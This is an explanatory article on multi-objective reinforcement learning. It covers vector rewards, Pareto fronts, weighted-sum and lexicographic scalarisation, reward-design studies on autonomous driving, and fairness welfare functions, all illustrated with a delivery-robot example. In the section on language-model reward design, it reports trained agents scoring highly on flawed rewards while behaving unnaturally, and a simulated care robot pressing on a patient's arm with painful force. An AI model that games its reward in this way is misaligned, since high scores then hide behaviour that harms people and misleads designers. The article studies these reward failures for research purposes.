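# Multi-objective reinforcement learning, hand-tuned reward weights and the need for accurate rewards

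## Rewards, returns and problems with several objectives

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for problems with more than one goal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns which bring the most reward, a single number it receives after each action. Designers who care about several things, such as a robot's speed and safety, usually combine them into that one number and adjust the weights by hand until they like the result. Multi-objective methods keep a separate reward for each goal and handle the trade-off between goals in a separate, explicit step. Both approaches need rewards that measure the goals well.

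Most practical decisions have several goals. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operators want to produce energy, supply farmers in the dry season and keep the risk of flooding low. Storing more water for the farmers raises the lake and makes a flood more likely. Similarly, a doctor wants an effective treatment with few side effects. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) adds the example of an autonomous vehicle that should save both travel time and fuel. Some decisions have many more goals, and Hayes and colleagues cite an analysis that lists about seventeen objectives for the purchase of a single tank.

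### Agents, actions and policies

In reinforcement learning, an agent, the part of the system that learns and decides, interacts with its environment, which is everything outside the agent. The agent observes the environment's state and picks an action. One time step later, it receives a reward, observes the new state and picks another action. Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, propose that any problem of learning goal-directed behaviour reduces to three signals: states, actions and rewards.

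*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as a simple example. The state is the room's temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first, the thermostat turns the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds of trial and error, it learns that it earns more reward by turning the heater on when the room is cold and keeping it off when the room is warm.

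The thermostat ends up with a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, or state. An example is "Heat whenever the room is below 70°F." This policy is deterministic because it fixes a single action for every state. A stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the actions, and the agent picks one at random according to those probabilities.

Anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to its environment. This includes a robot's motors, joints and sensors, as well as the calculation of the reward, even when it runs on a chip inside the robot. The reward defines the task, and an agent that could rewrite it would have no task left. The designer is therefore responsible for the reward. The agent will pursue whatever the reward measures, which is why Sutton and Barto insist that rewards must "truly indicate what we want accomplished". They give the example of a chess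 program rewarded for capturing pieces, which might learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

### From single rewards to returns

A single reward is weak evidence of how good a policy is, because an action taken now also affects which rewards the agent can get later. Researchers therefore judge a policy by its return, which is the total reward (often discounted over time) that the agent collects in one run. Some tasks, such as playing chess or finding a way through a maze, divide naturally into runs that end, called episodes. In these tasks, the return can be the undiscounted sum of the rewards.

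Other tasks go on indefinitely, and a plain sum could then grow without limit. The usual remedy is a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to how far off it lies:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here G is the return and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards in the order in which they arrive. The sum is finite if γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0, the return is just the next reward, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards get nearly full weight.

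Discounting also favours faster agents. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a single reward of 1 at the end of a task. An agent that finishes in 15 steps collects 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, and one that needs 17 steps collects about 0.84. The faster agent scores higher even though the designer put no reward on speed. Murphy adds that discounting can be interpreted as a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at each step. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, a discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. A designer who chooses γ therefore also decides how heavily to penalise delay, and may not notice doing so.

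The same policy can earn different returns from run to run, because the environment does not always respond to an action in the same way. Researchers therefore compare policies by their expected return, the average over many runs, which they also call the policy's value.

### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process, or MDP, gathers these pieces into one mathematical object. Roijers and colleagues define it by six parts:

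- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), the expected immediate reward for that step;
- a distribution μ over the states in which a run can begin;
- the discount factor γ.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and the next reward depend only on the present state and action. This is best understood as a requirement on the description of the state, which has to include anything in the past that affects the future.

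The reward function in this definition returns one number, and designers routinely combine more than one concern in it. Sutton and Barto describe an office robot that collects empty drink cans. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. With a low battery, it can search for more cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or go home to recharge, but searching risks running the battery flat. How much risk is worth taking depends on the penalty of 3, which makes one rescue as bad as three cans are good. They also describe a robot arm that receives 1 for each object it picks up and places, minus a small amount for jerky motion. Each robot formally has a single objective, but its reward combines two, with a relative weight that somebody chose.

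With a scalar reward, the designer can always rank two policies from a given starting state, because the expected return of one is greater than, equal to or less than that of the other. Also, in any MDP with finitely many states and actions, no end point and a discounted sum of scalar rewards as the objective, at least one optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

### Rewards as a vector

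A multi-objective Markov decision process, or MOMDP, changes one of the six parts. The reward function now returns a list of numbers, a vector, with one entry for each objective. An objective is one of the goals that a designer wants served, and the entry that goes with it is its per-objective reward. *Multi-objective dynamic programming with limited precision* (2020) calls this the "only apparent difference" from the ordinary case. States, actions and transitions stay as they were, and so does the discount factor, which applies equally to every entry. The value of a policy π becomes a vector too:

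**V**(π) = E[**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + …]

Bold letters stand for vectors, and E stands for the average over many runs. The vectors add entry by entry, so speed and safety have separate totals.

*From Intents to Actions* (2026), a work on self-managing communication networks, notes that objectives "can either conflict or complement each other". When they complement each other, a policy that improves one may improve the rest, and a single policy may be best on all of them. When they conflict, the problem is harder, and the small change to the reward function has a large consequence.

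When returns are vectors, one policy is clearly better than another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Policies can't be ranked this way if the first is ahead on objective i and the second on objective j. The result is a partial ordering, in which only some pairs of policies are ranked.

With scalar rewards, one policy may have the higher return from one starting state and the lower return from another, so that neither is better everywhere. Roijers and colleagues point out that this problem disappears once the starting state is fixed, since two single numbers can always be ranked. With several objectives, the returns are vectors, which may be impossible to rank even then. More training or data will not help, because the values may already be exact. Ranking them requires information about how much the people concerned care about each objective,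 for instance a utility function, which measures how much a given combination of returns is worth to them.

### A delivery robot with three policies

Suppose a small robot delivers ten parcels per shift along city pavements. Its designer wants it to be fast and safe, and writes one reward for each goal. At every door, the robot receives a speed reward of 1 if the parcel is on time and 0 otherwise, and a safety reward of 1 if it stayed at least a metre from every pedestrian on the way and 0 otherwise. The two rewards form a pair, with speed first, so a late delivery that kept this distance earns (0, 1), and an on-time delivery that came too close to a pedestrian earns (1, 0).

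To satisfy the Markov condition, the robot's state must include its position on the map, how long the parcel has been under way and how close the robot has come to anyone so far. Otherwise, the reward at the door would depend on information missing from the state. The shift ends after ten parcels, so the returns can be plain sums without discounting. For example, three deliveries that earn (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) add up to (2, 2).

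The designer has three policies to choose from, all of them deterministic. The table gives their expected returns for a shift.

| Policy | Behaviour | Speed return | Safety return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Drives at full speed and gives way to nobody | 10 | 0 |
| B | Slows down on some busy stretches and hurries through others | 4 | 4 |
| C | Creeps along and stops whenever a person comes near | 0 | 10 |

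Policy A delivers every parcel on time but passes too close to somebody on every trip. Policy C always keeps its distance but is always late. Policy B averages four on-time deliveries and four trips without passing too close to anyone per shift.

A is six points ahead of B on speed and four behind on safety. B is four points ahead of C on speed and six behind on safety. A is therefore ten points ahead of C on speed and ten behind on safety. Each policy in a pair is better on one objective, so the partial ordering does not rank any of the three pairs. It can still rule out some policies. A policy worth (3, 3) would lose to B on both objectives, and the designer could discard it without asking anyone about their priorities.

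A's lead of six on speed and B's lead of four on safety don't show that A is better overall, because the points measure different things. A speed point is a punctual parcel and a safety point is a trip without a close pass, and the table doesn't establish that the two are worth the same. If the designer had given 100 points for each careful trip, B's safety return would be 400 and its lead over A would be far larger, although the robot would drive exactly as before. The partial ordering would not change, because multiplying either column by any positive number leaves A ahead of B on speed and behind it on safety.

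The table also assumes that someone can write a formula for each objective. A metre of clearance is easy to compute, but it is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what the designer wants, and a robot can frighten people from two metres away. Another approach is to learn the reward from people's judgements. In a human comparison, a person looks at two outputs, or at two short stretches of an agent's behaviour as in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), and says which is better. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that people are asked to compare pairs because the scores they give one at a time are inconsistent. A reward model is a learned function that predicts a reward, usually after training on many such comparisons. Training a policy on such a model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In standard RLHF, the model returns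 one number, like the reward of an ordinary MDP.

The designer of the delivery robot therefore faces three questions. What does she gain by keeping speed and safety separate instead of adding them up with hand-tuned weights? What must she still do, given that each column of the table is only as good as the reward behind it? And how does keeping them separate compare with learning a single reward from people's comparisons, which requires no formula for speed or safety?

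## Tuning reward weights by hand

The simplest thing the delivery robot's designer can do is add her two rewards together. She picks a weight for speed, w₁, and a weight for safety, w₂, and at each door the robot receives

r = w₁ × speed reward + w₂ × safety reward

This is a scalarisation, a rule that turns several rewards or returns into one number. The designer trains the robot on r with an ordinary algorithm and watches how it drives. If she dislikes what she sees, she changes a weight and trains the robot again, repeating this until the behaviour looks acceptable. This loop is hand-tuned scalarisation. Hayes and colleagues describe the same routine for their reservoir. An engineer sets a large penalty for a flood, a reward for the power produced at each time step and a smaller penalty whenever the farmers go short of water, then revises the numbers until the dam's controller performs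 acceptably.

Anyone who can train an agent can run this loop without a special algorithm, but the results can be confusing. With weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for safety, policy A earns 6 per shift while B and C earn 4 each, so the robot learns to drive at full speed. If the designer then swaps the weights, C earns 6 and the robot learns to creep. At 0.5 each, A and C tie at 5 and B still earns 4. No pair of positive weights gives B the highest total, so however finely she adjusts them, the robot jumps from one extreme to the other. She might reasonably conclude that no compromise exists, even though B is one.

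### Five objections and some replies

Hayes and colleagues, who favour multi-objective methods, make five objections to this workflow. One is that the search is "semi-blind". The designer tries a handful of weightings and stops at the first acceptable one, so she cannot tell whether the resulting policy is far worse than the best one available.

Hayes and colleagues give the example of two studies on a wet clutch, a transmission clutch whose plates run in oil. The controller moves a piston, and it should engage the clutch quickly and smoothly without losing much torque. Van Vaerenbergh, Rodriguez and colleagues (2012) trained a controller on a single discounted reward that covered these aims implicitly, and the results were acceptable. Brys, Van Moffaert and colleagues (2013), in *On the Behaviour of Scalarization Methods*, then tried several ways of combining the objectives, with various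 settings. According to Hayes and colleagues, some of the resulting policies were better than the original ones.

The first acceptable clutch controller was not the best one. But Brys and colleagues also reduced the objectives to one number before optimising, so the improvement came from a wider search. An engineer sweeping the weights with a script might have achieved some of the same improvement. Defenders of tuning can add that every extra training run costs money and that customers often want only an acceptable clutch.

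Hayes and colleagues also object that tuning leaves value judgements to engineers. Whoever sets the reservoir's weights decides how much flood risk people should bear in return for more electricity, which is a decision for a government. It is also hard to choose weights that produce a desired outcome, because outcomes need not change in proportion to weights. Doubling the weight on power, for example, may not double the average power output.

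An engineer could ask the government for prices before training and use them in the reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest expressing every term of a driving reward in money, so that the terms can be added without separate weights. Some of the prices already exist. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life, which it uses to price small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million. Knox and colleagues also point out that after multi-objective training, somebody must still choose how to combine the objectives. But officials can then compare finished policies and see what behaviour they are choosing, which they can't do when they set prices in advance.

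A single reward makes an agent's behaviour harder to explain. If a household robot smashes a vase and its owner asks why it didn't swerve, an agent with one combined value can report only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. An agent with separate values could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then tell whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or the designer gave that risk too much weight, which are faults that need different fixes. A tuner can get much of this benefit by training on the weighted sum and learning to predict each component separately, but that requires keeping a vector of rewards, as Hayes and colleagues recommend.

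Some preferences don't fit into a weighted sum. Suppose the city fines the delivery company unless at least four trips in a shift are careful. The fourth careful trip is worth far more than the tenth, but a weighted sum values them equally. Hayes and colleagues explain that applying a non-linear utility function to the totals breaks the additivity that many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on. They see the same problem when a designer wants fair outcomes for several people. But they concede that in some domains the loss from using a weighted sum may be minor. This is the best defence of tuning weights for such preferences, and it is plausible wherever the available policies differ only slightly.

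Finally, people's priorities can change. If the delivery company decides next year that safety matters more, a robot trained on one reward needs retraining, while a multi-objective system that has already learned several policies can switch to another. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car whose fuel costs change with the price of petrol. However, learning many policies in advance takes more computation than learning one, and much of it is wasted if preferences don't change. Retraining a small agent in simulation may take minutes, so the need to retrain is a more serious objection for a reservoir or a fleet of cars already in service.

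### How designers tune in practice

Most of the evidence on what designers do comes from studies with overlapping authors. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to autonomous driving and examined ten of them in detail, usually by writing to the authors. Eight of the ten groups explained how they had arrived at their reward, and all eight had written a weighted sum and adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. This is a small sample, but the difficulty was already well known. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues had listed "multi-objective or poorly specified reward functions" among nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside the laboratory in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020).

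Thirteen of the 19 papers also used reward shaping, which means adding rewards that guide the agent towards good behaviour instead of measuring results. One paper penalised every lane change, which may help an agent early in training but also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Some shaping methods provably leave the best policies unchanged. Eight of the ten papers studied in detail used shaping, and none of them separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed such a guarantee.

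Knox and colleagues turned their findings into eight sanity checks, which a designer can apply to a reward without training anything.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward includes guidance on how to act, with no guarantee that it is harmless |
| Preference orderings | People agree that one trip is worse, but it earns the higher return |
| Risk tolerance | The returns justify a gamble that people would refuse |
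| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents keep doing something undesirable because it earns reward |
| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out a result that people care about |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same result |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusted the reward to make agents perform better |
| Incomplete description | The published account omits the reward, discount factor, step length or end conditions |

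A reward that fails any of the top four checks is definitely faulty, but failing one of the others is only a reason to look more closely.

The check on preference orderings takes only arithmetic. Knox and colleagues compare a car that crashes halfway through its trip with one that stays parked, and assume that everybody would rather it stayed parked. They apply this to the reward published with CARLA, an open driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 per km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1, and up to 2 points each for straying onto the pavement or into the other lane. The estimated returns for a one-kilometre trip at 60 km/h are:

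- success: 1,000 + 3 = 1,003;
- crash halfway, with total damage and the car in the other lane: 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501;
- parked: 0.

The crash scores 501 points more than staying parked, and it lowers the car's score by about as much as losing two metres of progress. Knox and colleagues could run this test on nine of the ten rewards, and the crash scored higher than staying parked under seven of them. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

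The other two rewards failed the check on risk tolerance. One of them, for crossing road junctions, gives estimated returns of −10.1 for a crash, −1 for staying put and 0.8 for a successful crossing. Driving and staying put are equally good when the probability of success, p, satisfies

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

This gives p ≈ 0.835, or about five successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so driving has a higher expected reward than waiting even if the car crashes roughly every 110 metres. Under the stricter of the two rewards, the threshold is about one crash per kilometre. That is still some 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

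Designers set such low penalties because an unskilled agent that faces a realistic penalty for collisions may correctly learn that it drives too badly to drive at all, and stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy instead, or gradually raising the collision weight to its true value during training. They also accept trial and error when a designer tunes a shaping reward that she keeps separate from the true one, or when she changes the true reward because watching the agent has changed her view of the task. For example, the delivery robot's designer might change the true reward if she noticed pedestrians flinching at a robot two metres away and realised that one metre of clearance was too little.

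### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Knox and colleagues suspected that a reward tuned by watching one agent might fail with another. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and the agent should avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

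Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions, each a different set of numbers. They trained agents on each one with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state, and ranked the functions by how well the agents kept themselves fed. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was between 0.04 and 0.12, so a reward function's success under one setting barely predicted its success under another. One function scored between about 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, and between about 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8. When they compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

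They also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to design a reward for the same task and choose an algorithm. When food and water lay in opposite corners, 53% of the submitted rewards no longer encoded the task. A common cause was that participants scored each state by how good it seemed and forgot that rewards accumulate. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks more or less sensible on its own.

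Booth and colleagues also concluded that 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfitted their reward, meaning that it suited their own algorithm and settings at the expense of others. They counted participants as overfitting if a reward they had tried earlier did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is lenient, because rankings vary so much between algorithms that a discarded reward can easily do better on one of them. The finding that half the rewards were wrong for the task is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on the learning algorithm.

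The study used a single toy task with only one real objective, so it shows how badly people choose reward numbers by hand but shows little about trade-offs. A designer who keeps separate rewards for speed and safety but tunes each by trial and error runs the same risk. In a survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

### Scoring a reward before training

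Watching a trained agent tests the reward and the algorithm together. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a way to test the reward alone, called the trajectory alignment coefficient. A trajectory is the record of one run. Someone who knows the task compares pairs of trajectories, the designer computes which of each pair earns the higher return, and the coefficient measures the agreement:

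σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only by the person. The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for full disagreement. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant doesn't change the result.

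In one driving example, a safe drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above the parked car, though most people would rank it below. The three outcomes and this policy form six pairs. The two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

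Eleven practitioners then chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the reward that trained better agents in 65% of cases when they saw only the rewards, and in 93% when they also saw the coefficients. Their average rating of the mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. These results somewhat overstate the method's benefit. The "expert" ranking of trajectories came from the task's true score, so the coefficient carried information about the right answer, and the study didn't count the time needed to produce a ranking.

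In a more realistic follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights from scratch for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down between two flags. This time, one of the researchers supplied the preferences by judging video clips by eye. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time otherwise. One group had six people and the other had five, so the size of that gap is very uncertain. Designers who had the coefficient adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the rest, so it saved little labour.

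The coefficient also needs enough comparisons to work. In the racing game study *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Seno and colleagues (2025) found that it predicted preferences between trained agents clearly better than guessing only after about 100 comparisons. Their own design runs had collected at most 40. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, drop manual tuning altogether. Their procedure turns a task's objectives into measurable outcomes, selects some of these as reward terms and fits the weights by asking people which trajectories they prefer. The people who answer therefore make the value judgement. The result is still a weighted sum, with the same limits on what it can express.

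### Handing the loop to a language model

Other researchers replace the person in this loop with a language model. The model writes the reward as code, a program trains agents on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) puts 14 published methods of this kind into one framework and compares six of them, using the same amount of training for each. In one run on a button-pressing task, a model wrote eight rewards at once, and the agents trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

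A model can try far more rewards than a person, which partly answers the complaint about semi-blind search. But extra rounds brought less and less improvement. According to the study, this is because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums and later revisions mainly adjust the coefficients, so the models end up tuning weights much as people do. Of 30 refinements to the loop that the researchers tested, only four clearly helped, and these were simple, such as giving the model a summary of the feedback.

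High scores also hid bad behaviour. Two of the researchers watched recordings of the trained agents and rated how natural they looked. In simulated humanoid tasks such as walking and crawling, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two raters are very few, but the robots flailed so wildly that the behaviour was hard to mistake. In another simulation, a care robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's main reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. It scored poorly on the benchmark's separate reward for the patient's preferences.

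## Rules for choosing between trade-offs

A designer who keeps speed and safety as separate returns must still choose one policy. She can discard the policies that nobody should want and then apply a rule to the rest. For the delivery robot, the policy she ends up with depends on the rule and sometimes on a single number in that rule.

### Which policies to keep

The designer can discard a policy if another one Pareto-dominates it. Policy π Pareto-dominates policy π′, written **V**(π) ≻ **V**(π′), if

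Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′) for every objective i, and Vᵢ(π) > Vᵢ(π′) for at least one

Here Vᵢ(π) is the expected return of π on objective i. The Pareto front is the set of available policies that no other available policy dominates. If Π stands for all the available policies, then

PF(Π) = {π in Π : no π′ in Π has **V**(π′) ≻ **V**(π)}

A, B and C are all on the front. Discarding a dominated policy is safe if gaining on one objective without losing on another always makes people better off. Roijers and colleagues find it hard to think of a natural utility function that breaks this condition.

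If the designer knows that her utility function is a weighted sum, she can discard more. She then needs only the convex hull, which contains the policies that are best for at least one set of weights:

CH(Π) = {π in Π : for some **w**, **w**·**V**(π) ≥ **w**·**V**(π′) for every π′ in Π}

The weights in **w** are positive and add up to 1, and **w**·**V**(π) is the weighted sum of the returns. Since no pair of weights gives B the highest weighted sum, the robot's hull contains only A and C.

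A person can still reasonably prefer a policy outside the hull. Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may choose the mixed site to satisfy clients with different interests, even if no pair of prices makes it the most valuable. The owner's utility function then isn't a weighted sum.

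The front and the hull can both contain policies that nobody needs, such as several with identical returns. A coverage set is a selection from them that still includes a best policy for every utility function u under consideration:

for every u, some π in the coverage set has u(**V**(π)) ≥ u(**V**(π′)) for every π′ in Π

A and C form a coverage set for all weighted sums. To cover every increasing utility function, the designer must also keep B.

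This changes if she lets the robot choose between policies at random. Suppose it tosses a coin before each shift and follows A on heads and C on tails. Its expected return is

0.5 × (10, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 10) = (5, 5)

This dominates B's (4, 4), as does any mixture that uses A between 40% and 60% of the time. A convex coverage set contains an optimal policy for every weighted sum of the objectives, and mixtures of its policies can match or beat any other policy on expected returns. Roijers and colleagues conclude that a designer needs a full Pareto coverage set only if she wants several policies to choose from, her utility function may be non-linear, and her policies must be deterministic. The last condition is common in practice. Few patients would accept a treatment chosen at random, and Hayes and colleagues rule out a reservoir policy that has some chance of opening the gates and flooding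 a town.

### Five rules for picking one

The table applies five common rules to the robot's three deterministic policies.

| Rule | Policy it selects | Result for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The one with the highest weighted total | A if speed has the larger weight, C if safety does |
| Lexicographic order | The best on the top-priority objective, with the next objective breaking ties | A if speed comes first, C if safety does |
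| Worst objective (max-min) | The one whose lowest return is highest | B |
| Thresholds | Any that reaches a set minimum on every objective | B if both minimums are 4 |
| Constraint | The best on one objective among those that reach a minimum on another | B for maximum speed with a safety return of at least 4 |

A weighted sum works well when each goal has a market price. The mining company can value each site's output at the current price per kilo. If prices change daily, it can keep a coverage set of policies and choose the best one for that day's prices each morning.

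Lexicographic order suits goals that should never be traded against each other. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, some of which take absolute priority over others. Applied strictly, the rule is extreme. With safety first, C's (10, 0) would beat a policy worth (9.9, 10) if safety were the left-hand number, so a tiny gain in safety would outweigh ten punctual parcels. Skalse and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance ε, and keep every policy that comes close enough to the best on the top objective:

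Π₁ = {π in Π : max V₁ − V₁(π) ≤ ε}

They then compare the policies in Π₁ on the next objective. With safety first and a tolerance below 6, the robot still uses C. From 6 up to just below 10, B also qualifies and is chosen because it is faster. At 10, A also qualifies and is chosen. Changing the tolerance alone can therefore move the robot from its safest policy to its least safe one, even though safety nominally comes first.

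The worst-objective rule maximises the smallest return:

max over π of min over i of Vᵢ(π)

*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon et al., 2024) recommends maximizing the lowest return among the objectives, because a weighted sum can leave one objective very low even when the weights look sensible. The designer can't foresee this, since it depends on which combinations of returns a policy can achieve.

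The rule has no weights, but it depends on the units. Suppose the robot had another policy worth (6, 3). The rule would choose B, because B's lowest return is 4 and the new policy's is 3. If the designer then counted each careful trip as two points, the returns would become (6, 6) for the new policy and (4, 8) for B, and the rule would choose the new policy. The rule also ignores improvements to objectives other than the worst one, so it treats (4, 4) and (9, 4) as equally good. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) lists a version that replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation, which should lead to less conservative policies.

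Another way to reach compromises such as B is to measure how far each policy falls short of an ideal point **p**. The Tchebycheff function, which Roijers and colleagues discuss, penalises the largest weighted shortfall and adds a small penalty for the total:

ψ = −max(wᵢ|pᵢ − Vᵢ|) − ε Σ wᵢ|pᵢ − Vᵢ|

With an ideal of (10, 10), weights of 0.5 and ε = 0.01, B scores −3.06, while A and C each score −5.05. Every policy on the Pareto front is best under this function for some choice of weights, which isn't true of a weighted sum.

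Thresholds can leave several acceptable policies or none. If the designer demanded at least 5 on both objectives, she would have to reject all three. Thresholded lexicographic ordering avoids this by comparing policies on one objective at a time, in order of priority, and giving no credit for returns above a threshold. With safety first and a threshold of 4, B and C tie on safety and B wins on speed. But such policies are difficult to learn. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports that earlier methods were heuristics without guarantees, and that some could fail to reach the goal.

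Under a constraint, any policy that misses the minimum ranks below every policy that meets it, however well it does on other objectives. If the designer raised the minimum safety return from 4 to 5, the robot would switch from B to C and deliver nothing on time. She therefore needs to know roughly what returns are attainable before she sets the minimum. Lexicographic order maximizes safety first and needs no such estimate, which Skalse and colleagues see as an advantage.

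### When each objective stands for a person

The two returns could also describe benefits to two people, such as a customer who wants punctual parcels and a neighbour who wants space on the pavement. The question is then partly one of fairness. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning with Average and Discounted Rewards* (2020) sets three conditions for a fair solution:

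- efficiency: no other available solution Pareto-dominates it;
- impartiality: people in the same position receive the same treatment;
- equity: moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement.

The equity condition ranks (6, 4) above A's (10, 0), because it moves four points from the customer to the neighbour. But it doesn't rank B above A, since B's total is only 8. Hayes and colleagues describe a test that considers both the total and its distribution. It sorts the returns from lowest to highest and lists their running totals, which form the Lorenz vector. A and C both have the Lorenz vector (0, 10), and B has (4, 8). Neither vector dominates the other, so this test doesn't settle the choice either.

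The generalised Gini welfare function settles it by giving the worst-off person the largest weight:

GGF(**v**) = w₁v₍₁₎ + w₂v₍₂₎ + … + w_d v₍d₎

Here v₍₁₎ is the lowest of the d people's returns, v₍₂₎ is the next lowest, and so on. The weights are positive and decreasing. Economists first used this function to measure income inequality, as *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, B scores 4 and A and C score 3. With 0.55 and 0.45, A and C score 4.5 and B still scores 4. Both sets of weights satisfy the definition, so someone must decide how much priority the worst-off person deserves. Putting all the weight on the lowest return gives the worst-objective rule.

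Nash welfare has no weights. It multiplies the returns and takes the root:

NSW(**v**) = (v₁ × v₂ × … × v_d)^(1/d)

Under Nash welfare, A and C score 0 because one person gets nothing, and B scores √16 = 4. The policy worth (6, 3) would beat B with √18 ≈ 4.24. Counting careful trips double would raise that policy's score to 6 and B's to about 5.66, so it would still win. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, report as an argument for Nash welfare that rescaling an objective doesn't change which policy wins. However, Fan, Tian and Peng (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, show that even approximately maximising expected Nash welfare is intractable in general, including in problems small enough to list every state in a table.

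People usually care about several goals and disagree about their importance. For such cases, Vamplew and colleagues suggest keeping shared objectives such as speed and safety, giving each person a utility function over them, and applying the Gini function to the resulting utilities. This also keeps the reward vector short when many people are involved, which helps because most algorithms are efficient only with a few objectives, and most studies use two to four.

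Fairness functions make less sense when the objectives are just goals, such as speed and safety. Hayes and colleagues argue that "objectives are not agents" and criticise researchers who settle trade-offs by letting objectives vote or bargain. A company doesn't owe speed fair treatment, and it may care much more about safety.

### Average returns or single runs

A non-linear rule can give different answers depending on when the designer applies it. She can average the returns over many runs and then compute the utility of the average, which researchers call scalarised expected returns (SER). Or she can compute the utility of each run and average the results, which they call expected scalarised returns (ESR). If **G** is the vector of returns from one run, then

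SER = u(E[**G**])

ESR = E[u(**G**)]

If B earns exactly (4, 4) in every shift, it scores 4 by both SER and ESR under the worst-objective rule. The coin toss between A and C averages (5, 5), so it scores 5 by SER and beats B. But each shift earns either (10, 0) or (0, 10), and the minimum of each is 0, so the coin toss scores 0 by ESR, below B's 4.

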